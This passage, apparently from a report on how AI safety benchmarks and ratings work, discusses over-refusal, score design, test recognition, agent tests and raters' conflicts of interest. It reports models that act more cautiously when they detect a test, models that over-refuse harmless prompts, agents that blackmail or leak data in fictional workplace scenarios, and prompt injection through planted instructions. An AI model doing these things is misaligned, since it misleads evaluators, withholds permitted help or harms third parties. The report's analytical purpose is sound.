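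Newer models show a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with ability tests than with other tests of the same kind. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test that makes up a fifth of HELM Safety, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

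In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score treats both mistakes alike. A developer could therefore raise a model's HELM Safety average by improving its reasoning without making it less prejudiced.

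The correlation also depends on how the rater scores the answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. When they gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the score correlated at 0.71 with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they counted only the safe records, the same answers gave a correlation of 0.16. A rater should therefore report the correlation for the score it publishes.

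### Refusing everything

A model that refused every request would score well on most tests of harmful requests. In HELM Safety, it would score 1.00 on three of the five tests. On XSTest, it would correctly refuse the 200 unsafe prompts but wrongly refuse the 250 harmless ones, scoring 0.44. If it still answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions and got 95% right, its average would be 0.88, higher than R1's 0.87 and Grok-4's 0.84 in November 2025.

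Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless prompts that sound risky and counting the refusals. For example, a shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 such prompts, generated automatically. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests and reworded them into harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether each new prompt was harmless. A harder set contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused.

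Some of these prompts may deserve a refusal. The three-model panel let through 16% of the prompts that experts labelled harmful. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those remaining would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. More recent results show the same trade-off. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety tests. Models that did better on the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench did worse on the harmless ones in OR-Bench's hard set, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The researchers concluded that these tests partly measure the same trait,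 strictness, in opposite directions. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. These are four of their results on OR-Bench:

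| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The results probably differ partly because the two studies defined safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that refuses readily does well on safety and badly on over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could also pass by responding with harmless advice. Their sample of 21 models is also small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. But the Qwen result shows that a model can have low rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal, and the Airavata result shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

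A system can also refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A rater can show such differences by publishing the rate for each group.

### Putting over-refusal into a rating

One option is a weighted average of safety and over-refusal scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) recommends giving safety a weight of 0.3 to 0.5 for coding assistants and creative tools, where needless refusals matter more.

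Another option is an F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate).

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses it, treating refusals as flags. Precision is then the share of refusals that were justified, and the true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that were refused.

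A model can outscore others on F1 without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a model that called every record unsafe would have a precision of 0.527 and a true positive rate of 1. Its F1 would be 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested.

Three invented models show how much the mix of prompts matters:

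| | Refuses everything | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| Average, equal weights | 50 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| F1, equal numbers of each | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| F1, nine harmful per harmless | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

If a test has nine harmful requests for every harmless one, the useless model scores higher than the permissive one. A weighted average has the same problem if safety gets nearly all the weight. With a safety weight of 0.9, the useless model would score 90 and the permissive one about 82. The simplest protection is to require a system to answer a minimum share of harmless requests to pass.

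### Fitting to the test and recognising it

A developer can train a model on a rater's prompts, and shorter tests make this easier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three fixed sets of 25 prompts could recover the three main traits behind their eight tests, which together contain 5,255 prompts. This saves the rater money, but if the 75 prompts leaked, a developer could distort all three results by training on only those. Keeping prompts hidden is therefore more important for a short test than for a long one.

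A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than usual. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research examine early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this and other risks in 2025. The UK institute changed key features of the test environment to see how this affected the results.

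Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect the behaviour from a model's pattern of answers. They created known cases by telling models, in the system prompt, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every prompt in some runs, and in others only to the type of harm the model handled worst or only when a certain phrase appeared.

The detection method uses item response theory to find unlikely patterns of answers, such as when a model refuses prompts that trick most models but complies with prompts that nearly all models refuse. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some prompts.

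An alarm is a reason to investigate, but most alarms could be false. If 10 of 1,000 models behaved this way, the method would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. The experiment used models that were following an instruction, so it is weaker evidence about models that recognise a test on their own.

A model that is more cautious on every prompt looks just like a safer model. To detect this, the researchers compare its answers to 40 prompts with an estimate from earlier results. But if the model also recognised the earlier tests as tests, the comparison will show no difference. An operator such as the bank could get better evidence by mixing test conversations with ordinary ones and using the same accounts, system prompt and tools for both.

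### Chat tests and agents

In a chat test, the judge reads what a model writes. An agent can also send messages, run code or move money, so it may fail in what it does. Catteddu writes that assessing only the model "leaves substantial attack surface unmeasured". RiskRubric's new version is meant to test agents on complete tasks.

Tests designed for agents don't all measure the same thing either. Wang, Han and colleagues compared 18 models on AgentHarm, in which a user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks; InjecAgent, in which the agent reads planted instructions; and R-Judge. A higher score is better in every column.

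| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, safe records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 and the second-worst InjecAgent score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of Llama's high score may be due to its inability to do the tasks. For a company choosing an agent to read its email, the InjecAgent score is more relevant, because InjecAgent tests attacks by someone other than the user.

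Chat tests can still predict some agent behaviour. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a chat test of jailbreaks. Only 19 models were tested, so the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The same chat test had a correlation of only 0.21 with InjecAgent, which could be due to chance.

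An agent may also exceed its authority without being asked to do harm. Wang, Han and colleagues put models in fictional workplace scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. A chat rating based on refusals could not have measured this directly, because the scenarios contain no harmful request to refuse. Scores on AgentHarm, which gives models tools, had a correlation of only 0.13 with good behaviour in these scenarios, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. To find such failures, a rater has to give an agent a legitimate goal and a chance to overstep, then check what it does. Invented scenarios are only a substitute for real work, and a model may recognise them as tests.

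### Raters' interests

A security company that sells filters benefits if unprotected models look dangerous and its customers' systems look safe. It can produce that result without falsifying anything, by choosing attacks that its filter stops. Buyers should look for results that compare the filter with a competitor's on attacks the company didn't choose.

Developers can influence outside tests through payment, access and control over publication. The Future of Life Institute listed these terms in November 2025, mostly from the companies' own survey answers:

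| Developer | When outside evaluators may publish | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary of the findings |
| OpenAI | Without approval if they test the released model independently; earlier findings need approval | OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | It pays the evaluators and doesn't name them; its own staff rate the severity of the results |
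| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | It doesn't name the evaluators |
| Z.ai | After release, without approval | It works with an academy under a Chinese ministry |

A developer's control over publication is a greater concern than payment for the evaluation, because it lets the developer choose which results to publish. Payment doesn't make a result wrong, and few evaluators could afford to work unpaid. As an example of selective publication, suppose a system's true attack success rate is 10%, and five raters each test it on 200 different prompts. By chance alone, the lowest of the five measured rates would average about 7.6%. A developer who published only that result would make the system look safer than it is, even though the test was genuine.

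Disclosing a rater's interests warns buyers but doesn't correct the score. Hidden prompts help only if the developer doesn't keep a copy of them. OpenAI lets evaluators choose to have nothing stored, where technically possible, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't log the inputs or outputs.

An outside audit can check both the score and the developer's choice of what to publish. Under the European Union's AI code of practice, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access, information and time. Signatories may skip this if the model is proven comparably safe to another, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must not undermine a test by storing or analysing its prompts without permission. An audit is most useful if the auditor can publish an unfavourable result without the developer's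 consent.

### The case for imperfect ratings

Some differences are too large for these problems to explain. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, DeepSeek R1 7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.16%. A different judge would change both figures, but probably not their order. A buyer can reasonably reject a model, or require strong filters around it, based on a result like that, even if the same test couldn't show which of two models was safer if they scored 1% and 2%.

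Without ratings, buyers would often have only the developer's word. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the institute found no mention of outside safety testing before release for three of them (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). Outsiders can also help correct a flawed public rating. Ren, Desai and their colleagues could find the problems with BBQ because its questions and scoring method are public, whereas a developer's unsupported claim that its model is safe gives outsiders nothing to test.

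### What would show that a rating predicts harm

Researchers would have to finalize the ratings before counting harmful incidents. They could rate several dozen systems, follow them in use for a year, and have investigators who don't know the ratings count these incidents per million conversations. They would also need to record who uses each system, for what and with which safeguards, because a medical assistant will probably have more serious incidents than a recipe finder whatever their ratings.

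The rating should then predict incidents better than simpler information does. The developer's name alone might be a good predictor. Wang, Han and colleagues found that, after adjusting for general knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks in the fictional scenarios and more than half on the jailbreak test.

Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. If one system caused two incidents per million conversations and another caused four, researchers would need about 12 million conversations with each to detect the difference 80% of the time. They would also need many systems, because with about 20 they could reliably detect only correlations of around 0.6 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 systems.

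None of the studies described here checked whether a higher score means a safer system. Most compared tests with other tests. Wang, Han and colleagues came closest, by comparing safety scores with success at customer-service tasks, behaviour in fictional scenarios and resistance to jailbreaks, but they say that none of these measures estimates harm in deployment. Credit-rating agencies can compare their grades with later defaults. To do the same, raters of AI systems would need a record of incidents, with shared definitions and a measure of how much people used each system.

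A bank with two assistants in service could run a small version of the study by checking whether the assistant with the better data-extraction score also has fewer confirmed leaks per million conversations. Two systems are too few to validate a rating, but if the better-rated assistant leaked far more often, the bank would have good reason to examine what the test had missed.
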